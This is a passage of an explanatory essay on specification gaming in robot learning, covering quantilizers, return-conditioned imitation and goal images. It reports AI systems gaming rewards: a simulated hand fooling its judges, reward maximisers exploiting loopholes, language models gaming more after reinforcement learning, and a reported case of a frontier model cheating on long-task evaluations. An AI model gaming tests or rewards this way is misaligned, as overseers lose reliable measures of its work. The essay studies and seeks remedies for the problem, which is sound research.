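Retrying is mostly not specification gaming, though it looks like the most literal-minded of the five failures. When a target is purely over-specified, every outcome that matches it is acceptable, so a robot can't game the target by matching it. The robot that kept shifting a well-aligned bag of chips ended further from its target than it began. The one exception is when the target also leaves something out. If a robot sweeps the distractors onto the floor, out of the camera's view, the table matches the photograph but the operator is unhappy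 with the result, because the photograph doesn't show the floor.

Whether retrying counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on whether we take the specification to be the training labels or what the operator meant by the photograph. Each training label was a whole frame, so trying to reproduce the whole frame is consistent with the labels. But the operator meant the photograph as an example, so trying to reproduce all of it misinterprets the request.

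Whether the can on its side is specification gaming depends on whether a match requires only the right position or the right appearance too. If appearance counts, it can't be gaming, because the result doesn't match the goal image. It would be goal misgeneralisation if the policy had learned to treat a picture of a standing can as "a can in this place", even though its recordings contained enough to rule that interpretation out. In a comparable grid-world case from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to favour collecting shields over apples, although only apples had ever earned it a reward. But if the policy couldn't stand the can up at all, the case fails their capability condition for goal misgeneralisation, because the robot lacked the skill.

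The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera is a clearer case of specification gaming. It achieved its objective, the approval of its human judges, without grasping anything. The delivery robot whose reward counts only time and delivery also fits the definition exactly, because it hits a chair and still gets the requested return of 8.

The gamble is neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralisation. It isn't gaming because the robot either earns the requested return, which satisfies an operator who cares only about the return, or misses the target. Goal misgeneralisation requires a new situation, and the policy gambles in the same setting where people made the recordings, even when it fits them perfectly. If the training objective counted as a specification, the policy would be gaming it, since it satisfies the objective perfectly while losing money. But that would make the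 term useless, because it would cover every well-fitted network that disappoints its makers.

### Whether a bad match is enough

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the collision is specification gaming. With a target of 8, the delivery policy collides in 75% of its runs because it copies its 40 matching recordings, 30 of which include a collision. On one view this is gaming, because the robot met the target and the result was bad. The 2020 definition doesn't mention an optimiser. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also define gaming by its result, as an action that developers or users didn't intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) explicitly counts exploiting ambiguities as gaming.

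An advantage of this view is that we can apply it without knowing how the network chose its action. It also handles copied exploits sensibly. Suppose an older policy made the 30 recordings after learning by trial and error that collisions were not penalized. It would be strange to call a swerve into a chair gaming when the older policy did it, but not when the new policy copied it.

On the other view, the term applies only to an optimiser that finds a loophole. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced a master list of cases, calls gaming a "somewhat vague category" but says it refers to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that discovers an unintended way to obtain reward, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes one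 that exploits a literal reward. These descriptions concern agents that pursue reward, so applying them to a policy that samples from recordings extends them. Still, the delivery policy found no loophole. It reproduces the collision rate in its recordings, so if 3 of the 40 had contained a collision instead of 30, it would collide in 7.5% of its runs. On this view, its target was ambiguous, and the policy sampled one of the outcomes that fit it.

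Krakovna and colleagues can be cited for either side, since their definition concerns only the result but they also describe agents as exploiting loopholes. A formal definition doesn't settle the matter. *Detecting Proxy Gaming* reports one from a 2022 paper by Skalse and others, in which a proxy reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The delivery reward that leaves out collisions fails this test. Cutting the corner past the chair raises its return from 8 to 8.5, but the true return subtracts 5 points for the collision and falls from 8 to 3.5. The reward is therefore hackable, but this doesn't show that a policy that hits the chair has hacked it.

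The two mechanisms do differ in how they respond to a better learner. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A maximiser that discovers the shortcut past the chair will take it every time, whereas the sampling policy stays at 75% however well it fits. The broad use of the term is good enough for judging whether an attempt failed, but the narrow one is better for predicting what a more capable system will do because it distinguishes the two mechanisms.

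Evidence from language models also suggests that optimisation matters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models already gamed their tasks before this training, which raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it, which is hard to explain if the models were merely unsure what the user wanted.

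The problem persists in recent frontier models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the length of task the model could complete half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

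### Where each view looks for a remedy

Someone who calls every bad match specification gaming will look first at the specification. The designer can add a collision penalty to the reward, or the operator can add a second camera. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flaws in the reward, which call for a new reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for new constraints, and describes the boundary as fuzzy. A rail in front of the chair would be a new constraint. After changing the reward for a return-conditioned policy, the designer must also recompute the returns of the old recordings and retrain the policy, which is possible only if the recordings show which runs had collisions.

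Under the narrower view, the recordings also matter. If an engineer deletes the 30 deliveries with collisions, the ten that remain at a return of 8 are all collision-free, and a perfectly fitted policy stops hitting the chair even though the reward still doesn't penalise collisions. Deleting those recordings wouldn't help with an agent that learns by trial and error, because it could rediscover the collision. With an optimiser like this, the designer has to close the loophole, expect others, or limit how hard the agent searches.

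The remedy for a learned misreading is more varied training, as when 2% of CoinRun levels had coins in random places. Treating it as a lack of skill can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates them. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the agent also gets better at reaching the wrong goal. Similarly, if a planner's features barely distinguish a mug held in mid-air from a mug on the shelf, a better world model could make the planner hold the mug in mid-air more reliably.

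## Whether imitating recorded behaviour limits specification gaming

Imitation may limit how hard an agent searches for loopholes. For example, a delivery robot might work in a corridor with a vase that its reward doesn't account for. An agent that maximises reward will knock the vase over if that saves half a second. People who steer the robot by remote control drive around the vase because they know nobody wants it broken. Recordings of their driving contain information that the reward leaves out, so a policy trained on them may avoid the vase even when the operator requests a very high return.

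An argument made in 2022 for conditioned imitation turns this into a general claim:

1. People rarely do the unwanted thing in the recordings, whether or not the reward penalises it.
2. The trained model reproduces the recorded behaviour, so the unwanted thing stays rare.
3. If the operator asks for a good outcome, the model will therefore reach it in a way that people normally would.

Image generation offers an analogy. A program that adjusts an image's pixels to maximise a classifier's score for "cat" produces a jumble of whiskers and ears, whereas a model trained to imitate captioned pictures draws an ordinary cat when given the caption "cat". A reward maximiser is like the first program, because it will leave the range of normal examples wherever the score is higher.

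The argument has a gap, because behaviour that is rare across all the recordings could still be common among those that match the target.

### How much a target can raise the rate of bad behaviour

Let $B$ be the set of trajectories that contain the unwanted behaviour and $C$ the matching set. In a deterministic world, a perfectly fitted policy draws its behaviour from the matching recordings, so the behaviour occurs at the rate

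$$P(B \mid C) = \frac{P(B \cap C)}{P(C)} \le \frac{P(B)}{P(C)}.$$

The inequality holds because any trajectory in both sets is also in $B$. If the robot hits the vase in one recording out of 10,000 and the operator requests a return in the top 5%, the bound is $0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002$, or 1 in 500. This is because 500 of the 10,000 recordings have a return that high, and at most one of them shows the robot hitting the vase.

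| Recordings that match the target | Highest possible rate of hitting the vase |
|---|---|
| all | 1 in 10,000 |
| top half | 1 in 5,000 |
| top 5% | 1 in 500 |
| top 0.1% | 1 in 10 |
| top 0.01% | every time |

In the last row, the target is as rare as the bad behaviour, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The only recording that matches the target may be the one with the broken vase.

These are worst cases. If hitting the vase had no effect on the return, it would be as rare among the matching recordings as among the others. But a maximiser would exploit behaviour that raises the return, and such behaviour is more common among the best-scoring recordings.

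A similar bound applies to the amount of harm. If $c(\tau) \ge 0$ measures the harm in a trajectory, then $\mathbb{E}[c \mid C] \le \mathbb{E}[c] / P(C)$, so a target in the top 5% can raise the average harm at most twentyfold. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how often the robot runs. At a rate of 1 in 500, the robot has a 63% chance of breaking at least one vase over 500 deliveries, compared with about 5% at the recorded rate.

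When chance affects the outcome, the policy copies the actions in the matching recordings but cannot reproduce the chance events that contributed to their outcomes, so the bound no longer holds exactly. Russo's trust-region theorem still limits how far one round of conditioning moves the policy.

### Quantilizers

While at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with this kind of limit, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the best action in that distribution.

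MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. If its utility function counts only cancer rates, a maximiser might lower them by making some other fatal disease more common. People hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. Taylor shows that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on the trusted distribution when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

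Quantilizing also addresses a problem with *satisficing*, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser and hand decisions to it, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will seldom do this if such actions are rare in its trusted distribution.

A return-conditioned policy approximates a quantilizer if its target matches the top fraction $q$ of recorded returns. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes another approximation, which draws $N$ examples from the trusted distribution and takes the top $1/N$ of them, the single best. With 20 examples, the choice can be bad only if at least one of them is bad. If each has a 0.0001 chance of being bad, the chance of a bad choice is at most $20 \times 0.0001 = 0.002$, the same 1 in 500.

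Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what the recordings must be like for a guarantee. Write $U$ for the reward that the designer specified and $W$ for everything it omits, so that the true reward is $U + W$. Assume that $W$ is never positive and that its average over the recordings is at least $-k$. A quantilizer chooses any trajectory at most $1/q$ times as often as it occurs in the recordings, so its average true reward is at least

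$$\mathbb{E}_q[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the quantilizer's choices. If people collide once in 100 deliveries and a collision should cost 5 points, then $k = 0.05$. With $q = 0.05$, the omitted penalty costs the quantilizer at most 1 point per delivery on average. A maximiser that collides every time loses 5.

The guarantee depends on the reward omitting only bad things. If the people steering the robot collide often but also hold doors open for passers-by, and the reward counts neither, the courtesy offsets the collisions and the average of $W$ looks harmless. A quantilizer that selects the fastest runs may then keep the collisions and lose the courtesy. Carey proves that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Adding an imitation bonus to the reward doesn't help in general, because a high enough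 score can outweigh the bonus and lead the agent to take an action that no person took.

Quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. *Explained simply quantilizers* uses the example of trading stocks on separate days, where correlations between the days can compound into a worse result. If an agent picks from the top 10% on each of three days, some sequences of choices can become $10^3 = 1{,}000$ times as probable as they were in the trusted distribution. A robot that quantilized every movement would lose the guarantee within a few steps, so the ranking has to apply to whole trajectories. The advantage labels in recent robot policies select individual actions, so they are a less cautious form of conditioning than a target for the whole return.

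### Three ways to ask for a high return

The form of the request affects how strongly conditioning favours a loophole. Suppose a scanner at the end of the corridor registers deliveries. In 9,999 of 10,000 recordings, the robot makes an ordinary delivery and earns a return of 7 or 8. In the remaining recording, the robot carries the same parcel past the scanner three times in 10 seconds. The program counts three deliveries, so the return is $30 - 10 = 20$.

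| Request | How often a perfectly fitted policy uses the scanner trick |
|---|---|
| A return of exactly 8 | never |
| A return of exactly 20 | every time |
| A return in the top 5% of the recordings | 1 in 500 |
| Recordings weighted by $e^R$ | at least 94% |

A fixed target return acts like satisficing and is safe as long as ordinary behaviour reaches it. Setting the target at a percentile of returns gives a quantilizer. Exponential weighting samples each trajectory with probability proportional to $P(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}$, which gives the one recording of the trick at least $e^{12} \approx 163{,}000$ times the weight of any ordinary delivery, and more weight than all 9,999 ordinary deliveries combined.

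Exponential weighting may look like an odd choice, but it is the exact solution to a common problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P)$$

with $\beta = 1$. The second term penalises the policy for departing from the recorded distribution $P$. For other values of $\beta$, the weight is $e^{R/\beta}$. A penalty four times as strong would reduce the trick to less than 0.3% of attempts. If the trick returned 100 instead of 20, however, it would take over even at this strength. The percentile request would still produce it once in 500 attempts, because only the ranking of the returns matters there.

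Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss these methods for large language models. They value decision transformers because the operator can request a specific level of reward instead of "high reward" in general. This lets her avoid asking a model for more capability than it has, which would add risk without any benefit. They write that a decision transformer used with this restraint is effectively a quantilizer. But the same control makes it easy to request a reward far above anything in the data, and they consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

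### Shortcuts already in the recordings

The argument assumes that people made the recordings and behaved well. Robot datasets often include the output of scripts and older policies, and those policies may have learned to exploit the reward. In the earlier delivery data, 32 of 80 recordings contained a collision, and half of the 80 earned a return of 8. The bound on the collision rate for a target of 8 is therefore $0.4 / 0.5 = 80\%$, and the actual rate was 75%. Imitation gives almost no protection here because collisions were common in the recordings.

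Recordings made by people can also contain harm. People avoid harm they know about, but a remote driver who can't see the vase on camera won't steer around it. And anyone told to get the highest score may discover the scanner trick.

Showing that a behaviour is rare enough is also hard. If a reviewer watches 10,000 recordings and never sees a broken vase, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 recordings would include no broken vase about 5% of the time. For a target in the top 5%, the bound then rises from 1 in 500 to 3 in 500.

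### Imperfect fit and targets beyond the data

Even with good recordings, the bound of 1 in 500 applies only to a perfectly fitted policy. By the inequality used earlier, an excess loss of 0.02 allows an error of up to 0.1, fifty times the bound, even in a deterministic world. Reducing the error to 0.002 would require an excess loss of 0.000008 over the whole trajectory, or less than one ten-millionth per step in a run of 100 steps. Guarantees about rare events are therefore unlikely to hold in practice.

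The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because fitting errors aren't directed towards the vase. But they accumulate, and if the robot drifts close to the vase, the recordings contain little evidence of how to steer from there, because people avoided that position. Even a small error may be enough to hit the vase, since a path that clips it may differ by a few centimetres from one that passes it safely.

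Some weak evidence suggests that imitative models behave normally even with unfamiliar inputs. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced ordinary-looking pictures from a meaningless prompt. A robot is a harder case because each of its mistakes changes its next input.

If the target lies beyond every recorded return, $P(C) = 0$ and the bound is undefined. Rawat calls such a target "an extrapolation request". Tanaka and colleagues criticised the Decision Transformer for responding weakly to targets, but this weak response gives some protection, since a policy that ignored the target entirely would show the bad behaviour only at its recorded rate.

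Reward maximisers that learn from recordings also extrapolate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that choose actions without support in the data because the network that estimates the actions' value extrapolates badly. A maximiser searches for the highest estimate, so it tends to find these errors. A conditioned policy doesn't search for them unless it also uses value estimates to choose actions, as some methods for matching a target return do.

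### Further training on the agent's own attempts

A policy that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. The *online decision transformer* is meant to get past this limit. It first learns from existing recordings, then acts in its environment, adds its own attempts to the data and trains again. Each round changes the distribution of the training data, on which the limit depends.

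Suppose the program always requests a return in the top 5% and the scanner trick always ranks at the top. If each round replaces the data with the latest attempts, the trick's share of the data can grow twentyfold per round. One proposed safeguard is to keep some of the original human recordings in every round. The table shows how often a perfectly fitted policy would use the trick.

| Training round | Only new attempts after round 1 | Half human recordings | 97.5% human recordings |
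|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.37% |

The trick takes over almost as quickly when half the human recordings are kept. If $w$ is the share of the data that comes from the agent's own attempts, the trick's share grows by a factor of about $w/q$ per round, so it levels off only if $w$ is smaller than $q$. For a target in the top 5% ($q = 0.05$), at least 95% of the data would have to remain human, which would also slow any improvement the operator wants.

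The gradual rise gives people a chance to intervene. If the robot makes 1,000 attempts per round, about 2 use the trick after the first round of training and about 40 after the second. Anyone who notices these attempts can delete them or correct the reward. If no one notices them after either round, about 800 attempts will use the trick after the third.

After enough rounds, conditioning on success and maximising it are hard to tell apart. Brun and Sun show that repeated success conditioning approaches the best policy under whatever criterion defines success. Hubinger and colleagues think that training a language model on outputs selected for high reward is essentially reinforcement learning. They add that a model trained on its own outputs may begin to predict what an AI system would write instead of what a person would.

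### Whether one successful trick could take over at once

The growth in the table takes several rounds. A 2022 debate about online decision transformers was over whether a single success could change the policy immediately. The example was an agent that has stored 10,000 past attempts and aims for the top 5% of their returns. By chance, the agent finds a trick with a far higher return than any other attempt.

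The argument for a gradual change is that training rewards the network for predicting the stored attempts, and 499 of the 500 attempts in the top 5% don't use the trick. A network that switched to the trick would predict those 499 badly, so training should make the trick only slightly more probable.

The argument for a sudden change is that a network learns about the environment as well as how often things happened. If past returns averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the trick then returned 10,000, a sensible learner would conclude that it had badly misjudged the possible returns. It might now expect a top-5% return to be closer to 10,000 than to 125. A capable network may also plan. Some animals change their route through a maze after finding food in a new place only once, which suggests that they have updated a map instead of slowly changing a habit.

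The reply was that this describes a different algorithm. An online decision transformer stores its attempts, and an ordinary program computes the target from their returns, so the target doesn't depend on the network's own guess about the possible returns. If one of 10,000 stored attempts has a return of 10,000, the average rises by about 1 point and the 95th percentile stays at about 125.

A further objection was that the trick might give the agent enough control to produce any requested score exactly. Playing without the trick would sometimes score too high or too low, so the trick would be a more reliable way to hit even a modest target. This would be a serious problem for an agent that tries to maximise its chance of hitting the target. However, an online decision transformer learns to act as it did in past attempts that earned the target return. If none of those attempts used the trick,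 a well-fitted network should not use it either.

For the algorithm as described, the case for gradual change is stronger, but it holds only if the network fits the data well and the target is computed from stored returns. With exponential weighting, the change could be sudden. In the scanner example, one recording in 10,000 accounted for at least 94% of the behaviour. Even a gradual change may take only three or four rounds. The defender of gradual change said that the policy would "probably" not switch at once, and the critic objected that this is too weak for a safety property. That objection seems fair until someone measures how well such networks fit rare, extreme cases.

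### Experiments that compare imitation with maximisation

Carey ran the closest thing to a direct test, using three simulated tasks in which the written reward differs from what the designer wants.

| Task | Written reward | Intended result | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is at each step | reach the finish line quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
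| Hopper | average forward lean at the ankle | stay up and travel forward | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | game score | high score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People supplied 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For each task, Carey trained one network to imitate all the recordings and others to imitate only the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, ranked by the written reward. These networks approximate quantilizers, although they don't receive a target return as input. For comparison, reinforcement learning agents maximised the written reward.

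On all three tasks, the maximiser earned a high written reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximiser. This supports the view that imitation limits gaming. But selecting the best recordings clearly improved on plain imitation in only one case, the Hopper quantilizer trained on the top 1%. The less selective Hopper quantilizers did little better than the plain imitator, and the quantilizers on Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

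The theory would have favoured Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the omitted part of the reward can't be positive. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, since the top 1% contains about 38 recordings for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and only 4 for Video Pinball. Leaning forward was also correlated with better hopping in the human recordings, so ranking by lean selected good examples. The maximiser went far beyond the range in which that correlation held. Carey also notes that the networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer. In Hopper they output the expected movement of each joint, which reintroduces the averaging problem described earlier.

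No later experiment seems to have repeated this comparison with a return-conditioned policy. In 2026, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* introduced an environment with a known gap between the written and the true reward, which allows exact measurements of gaming. Its remedy is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent still maximises reward within set limits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Carey's results, but they didn't test conditioning on a return.

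Such an environment would also allow a direct test of the probability bound. Researchers could plant the scanner trick in 1, 10 or 100 of 10,000 otherwise honest recordings and train a return-conditioned policy, a plain imitator and a maximiser on each set. For a target return in the top 5%, a perfectly fitted policy should use the trick in at most 0.2%, 2% and 20% of attempts respectively. Any excess would measure the effect of imperfect fit. Then training the policy on its own attempts would show whether the trick spreads over several rounds or all at once.

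## Adding information to a goal image or a return

The operator has to indicate that she doesn't mind where the spoon lies, or someone has to build that information into the system. Neither more recordings nor a more cautious learner can reveal it.

Dropping a requirement about the spoon lets more recorded attempts match, but it may let in some that the operator would reject. Adding a requirement that nothing gets broken leaves fewer recordings to learn from, possibly too few.

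### Several photographs of success

Suppose the operator supplies five photographs of finished attempts, and a program discards every feature that differs between them. Take an irrelevant feature with two equally likely values, such as the spoon lying to the left or right of the bowl. If the photographs are independent, the spoon is on the same side in all five with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = \tfrac1{16}.$$

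Of ten such features, an average of $10/16 = 0.625$ survive five photographs, and there is a 52% chance that none do. Each further photograph halves the average, so after eight photographs it is below 0.1. Features that usually take the same value need more photographs to remove. If the spoon lies on the left 90% of the time, the probability that it is on the same side in all five photographs is $0.9^5 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.59$.

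The calculation no longer holds if the operator takes all five photographs on one afternoon, because the daylight, the tablecloth and the camera's exposure will hardly change. If six of the ten features stay fixed for the whole session, an average of $6 + 4/16 = 6.25$ features will be the same in all five photographs, and even a hundred more photographs that afternoon would still leave the six fixed ones. Splitting the five photographs between two independent sessions lowers the average to 3.25, because each of the six fixed features then has an even chance of differing between the sessions. Taking one photograph on each of five independent days brings the average back to 0.625.

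The operator wants the arm to leave the bowl alone, but the same rule can also discard that requirement. If the bowl started in a different place for each photographed attempt, its position varies across the photographs, so the program drops it from the target. The arm may then push the bowl aside and still match the target. Photographs of finished scenes can't distinguish "the bowl may be anywhere" from "the bowl must stay where it was", because they don't show where the bowl started.

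Nor do examples of success show how reliably each kind of ending counts as one. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, express the problem with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{success})\, P(\text{success})}{P(s)}.$$

The examples supply only $P(s \mid \text{success})$, which doesn't determine how often each state counts as a success. Suppose eight of ten success photographs show the mug at the left end of the shelf and two show it at the right. Different histories could produce these same photographs. If the operator left the mug at the left end 16 times and at the right end twice, the left end counted as a success half the time and the right end always did. If she left it at the left end 8 times and at the right end 20 times, the left end always counted as a success and the right end did only one time in ten.

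A learner therefore needs an assumption about $P(s)$. A common one is that the operator visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's recordings. This can mislead a robot whose body differs from the operator's. A person tidying up usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's recordings may mostly involve shelves near the floor. High shelves then look unusually good, though they may be much harder for the robot to reach. The paper also derives a cautious alternative that prepares for the worst possible $P(s)$.

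The method learns to predict whether an action will lead to a state like the examples, then favours actions that are likely to. It learned to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board, which none of the earlier methods in the comparison managed. It also worked in some experiments where the usual assumption was false.

### Conditioning on a distribution of goals

Instead of either keeping or discarding a feature, a target can specify how much it may vary. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, give the policy a probability distribution over goal states, $p_g(s; \omega)$, where the numbers $\omega$ describe the distribution. The policy learns to maximise

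$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log p_g(s_t; \omega)\Big],$$

so it seeks states that are probable under the goal distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the reward in state $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu).$$

The program can fit $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to a handful of successful end states. Suppose that in five examples the mug stands 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cm along the shelf. Its position has a mean of 50 and a variance of 800, while its height has a variance of only 0.25. Missing the mean by 20 cm along the shelf then gives a penalty of $\tfrac12 \times 400/800 = 0.25$, and being 5 cm too low gives a penalty of $\tfrac12 \times 25/0.25 = 50$.

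The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ encode relations between objects. Suppose the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, each object's position has a variance of 400, and the two positions have a covariance of 399. The penalty is then about 0.5 for moving both objects 20 cm in the same direction and about 100 for moving the fork alone by 20 cm.

Discarding weak evidence can also discard part of the intended outcome. Nasiriany and colleagues set every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ smaller than 0.25 to zero. With positions in centimetres, the entry for the mug's place along the shelf is $1/800$, so the requirement on that position would be dropped. A mug on a neighbouring cupboard of the same height would then match as well as one on the shelf. The fork's entries are about 0.5, so its relation to the plate would be kept.

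A single Gaussian also has only one peak. If a plant stands in the middle of the shelf, so that every example shows the mug at one end or the other, the peak is at the plant. The paper therefore also tests mixtures of four Gaussians, and for camera images it uses Gaussians over learned features.

In principle, a goal distribution can express any reward $r(s)$ that depends on the state, including a badly specified one, because one can set $p_g(s) \propto e^{r(s)}$. A policy conditioned on this distribution is trained by reinforcement learning to reach the most probable state instead of imitating recorded behaviour, so it loses whatever protection imitation gives. In robot manipulation tasks that no single goal state could describe, such a policy learned a broader range of skills than goal-conditioned policies did.

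### Instructions that pick out the relevant change

A written instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" doesn't mention the spoon or the daylight, so there is no need for several photographs to show that they are irrelevant. But most robot recordings have no written instruction. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) presents GRIF, a method that lets a policy learn from both 7,000 recordings with instructions and another 47,000 without them.

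One network turns an instruction $\ell$ into a list of numbers, $f(\ell)$. Another turns the first frame $s_0$ and the goal image $g$ together into a list of the same length, $h(s_0, g)$. Training pulls the two lists together when they come from the same recording and pushes them apart otherwise. With $c^+$ for the similarity of a true pair, $c_i^-$ for the similarities of mismatched pairs and $\kappa$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them, part of the loss is

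$$-\log \frac{e^{c^+/\kappa}}{e^{c^+/\kappa} + \sum_i e^{c_i^-/\kappa}}.$$

The other part swaps the roles of instructions and image pairs. A single policy then learns to predict the recorded actions from either list.

Including the first frame matters because instructions usually describe a change. "Move the pan to the left" describes the difference between two pictures rather than the content of one. The pair of frames also shows whether the bowl stayed where it was, which the five photographs did not. But the loss doesn't force the network to keep that information, because the lists can match perfectly without it if no instruction in the data concerns bowls.

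Myers and colleagues tested 15 instructions absent from the training data. GRIF did best in all three test scenes and clearly beat every other method on 8 of the 15 tasks. A policy trained only on the 7,000 labelled recordings completed none. The comparison shows that goal images help a robot follow instructions, but not that the instructions made the policy less sensitive to irrelevant detail in a photograph an operator gives it.

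An instruction can also distinguish outcomes that look the same. *FoAM* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) trains a policy that receives both a goal image and an instruction. In some of its simulated tasks, "pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" have the same first frame and the same goal image, because the block leaves the camera's view either way. The table gives average success over 50 trials per task. The unseen tasks used blocks in new colours.

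| The policy receives | 40 block tasks | 4 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 39% | 45% |
| Instruction | 71% | 0% |
| Both | 81% | 11% |
| Both, with an extra training objective | 91% | 66% |

Adding the instruction to the goal image doubled the success rate on the block tasks but cut it by three quarters on the unseen tasks. The policy had apparently come to depend on the wording, and the instructions for the unseen tasks used unfamiliar words. The extra objective, called foresight augmentation, seems to have restored the influence of the image. It requires the network to predict what the scene will look like after its actions and compares the prediction with the goal image.

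On a real robot the gains were smaller. The arm had to put a bitter melon on one of two layers of a locker, and the final image didn't show which. The full method succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for a policy that received only the instruction. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Masking what the task doesn't need

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use a language model to decide which objects a policy should see at all:

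1. A program lists the objects in the camera image, with their names and positions.
2. GPT-4, a language model, reads the instruction and decides which types of object and which colours are relevant.
3. The program produces a mask in which the relevant objects are white and everything else is black.
4. The policy learns to predict the demonstrated actions from the mask.

In a study, 18 participants took significantly less time to correct GPT-4's choices than to list the relevant features themselves, and the resulting policies performed about as well. In another test, the researchers trained policies on 50 demonstrations, then changed the objects' colours or added a distractor. Policies with masks performed better than a policy that imitated from the whole image. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, could consistently fetch fruit or throw away a drink after a single demonstration per task,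 and most failures came from wrong object names.

These policies did not use goal images, but applying the same mask to a goal photograph and the current view would remove the tablecloth from both.

Masking can also remove information the policy needs. Given "put the mug on the shelf", the language model might keep the mug and the shelf and delete the bowl. The policy then can't steer the arm around the bowl, because the bowl is missing from its input. In one of the paper's tasks, the robot must sweep a block without touching a pan, and the instruction mentions the pan. But a person asking for a mug is unlikely to list everything the arm should avoid.

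Peng and colleagues also tried giving the policy the original image alongside the mask. This version still beat ordinary imitation when the scene changed, so the robustness doesn't seem to require hiding the original image. They warn that some relevant features, such as the relative positions of objects, are hard to capture in a list of words.

### Separating the scene from what changes in it

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, get a similar separation from the recordings alone, without any words. Their model describes each camera frame $s_t$ with two sets of numbers. The context $z_c$ comes from the first frame of the attempt. The rest, $z_t$, has to supply whatever else the model needs to reconstruct the frame. Training charges a price for information in $z_t$ and none for information in $z_c$:

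$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_t \mid z_t, s_0)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid s_t, s_0)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the information in $z_t$. The colour of the tablecloth is already in the first frame, so encoding it again in $z_t$ would increase the penalty without reducing the error. The mug's position changes during the attempt, so $z_t$ has to encode it.

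When the operator supplies a goal image, the model extracts its $z_t$ and combines it with the context of the present scene, so the goal contains the present tablecloth whatever the photograph shows. The robot practises on goals that the model generates in the same way, so they match the scene in front of it. In a simulated test, an arm had to push a puck whose colour changed at random between attempts. An earlier method without the separate context never did better than random behaviour, because it kept generating goals with pucks of the wrong colour. The new method performed nearly as well as a learner that received the true positions. It also learned to push unfamiliar objects with a real arm.

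Using an old photograph as the goal image may still cause errors. In the training data, the first frame and the later frame always come from the same attempt, so the tablecloth never differs between them. If the tablecloth in the photograph is different, the encoder might treat it as something that changed.

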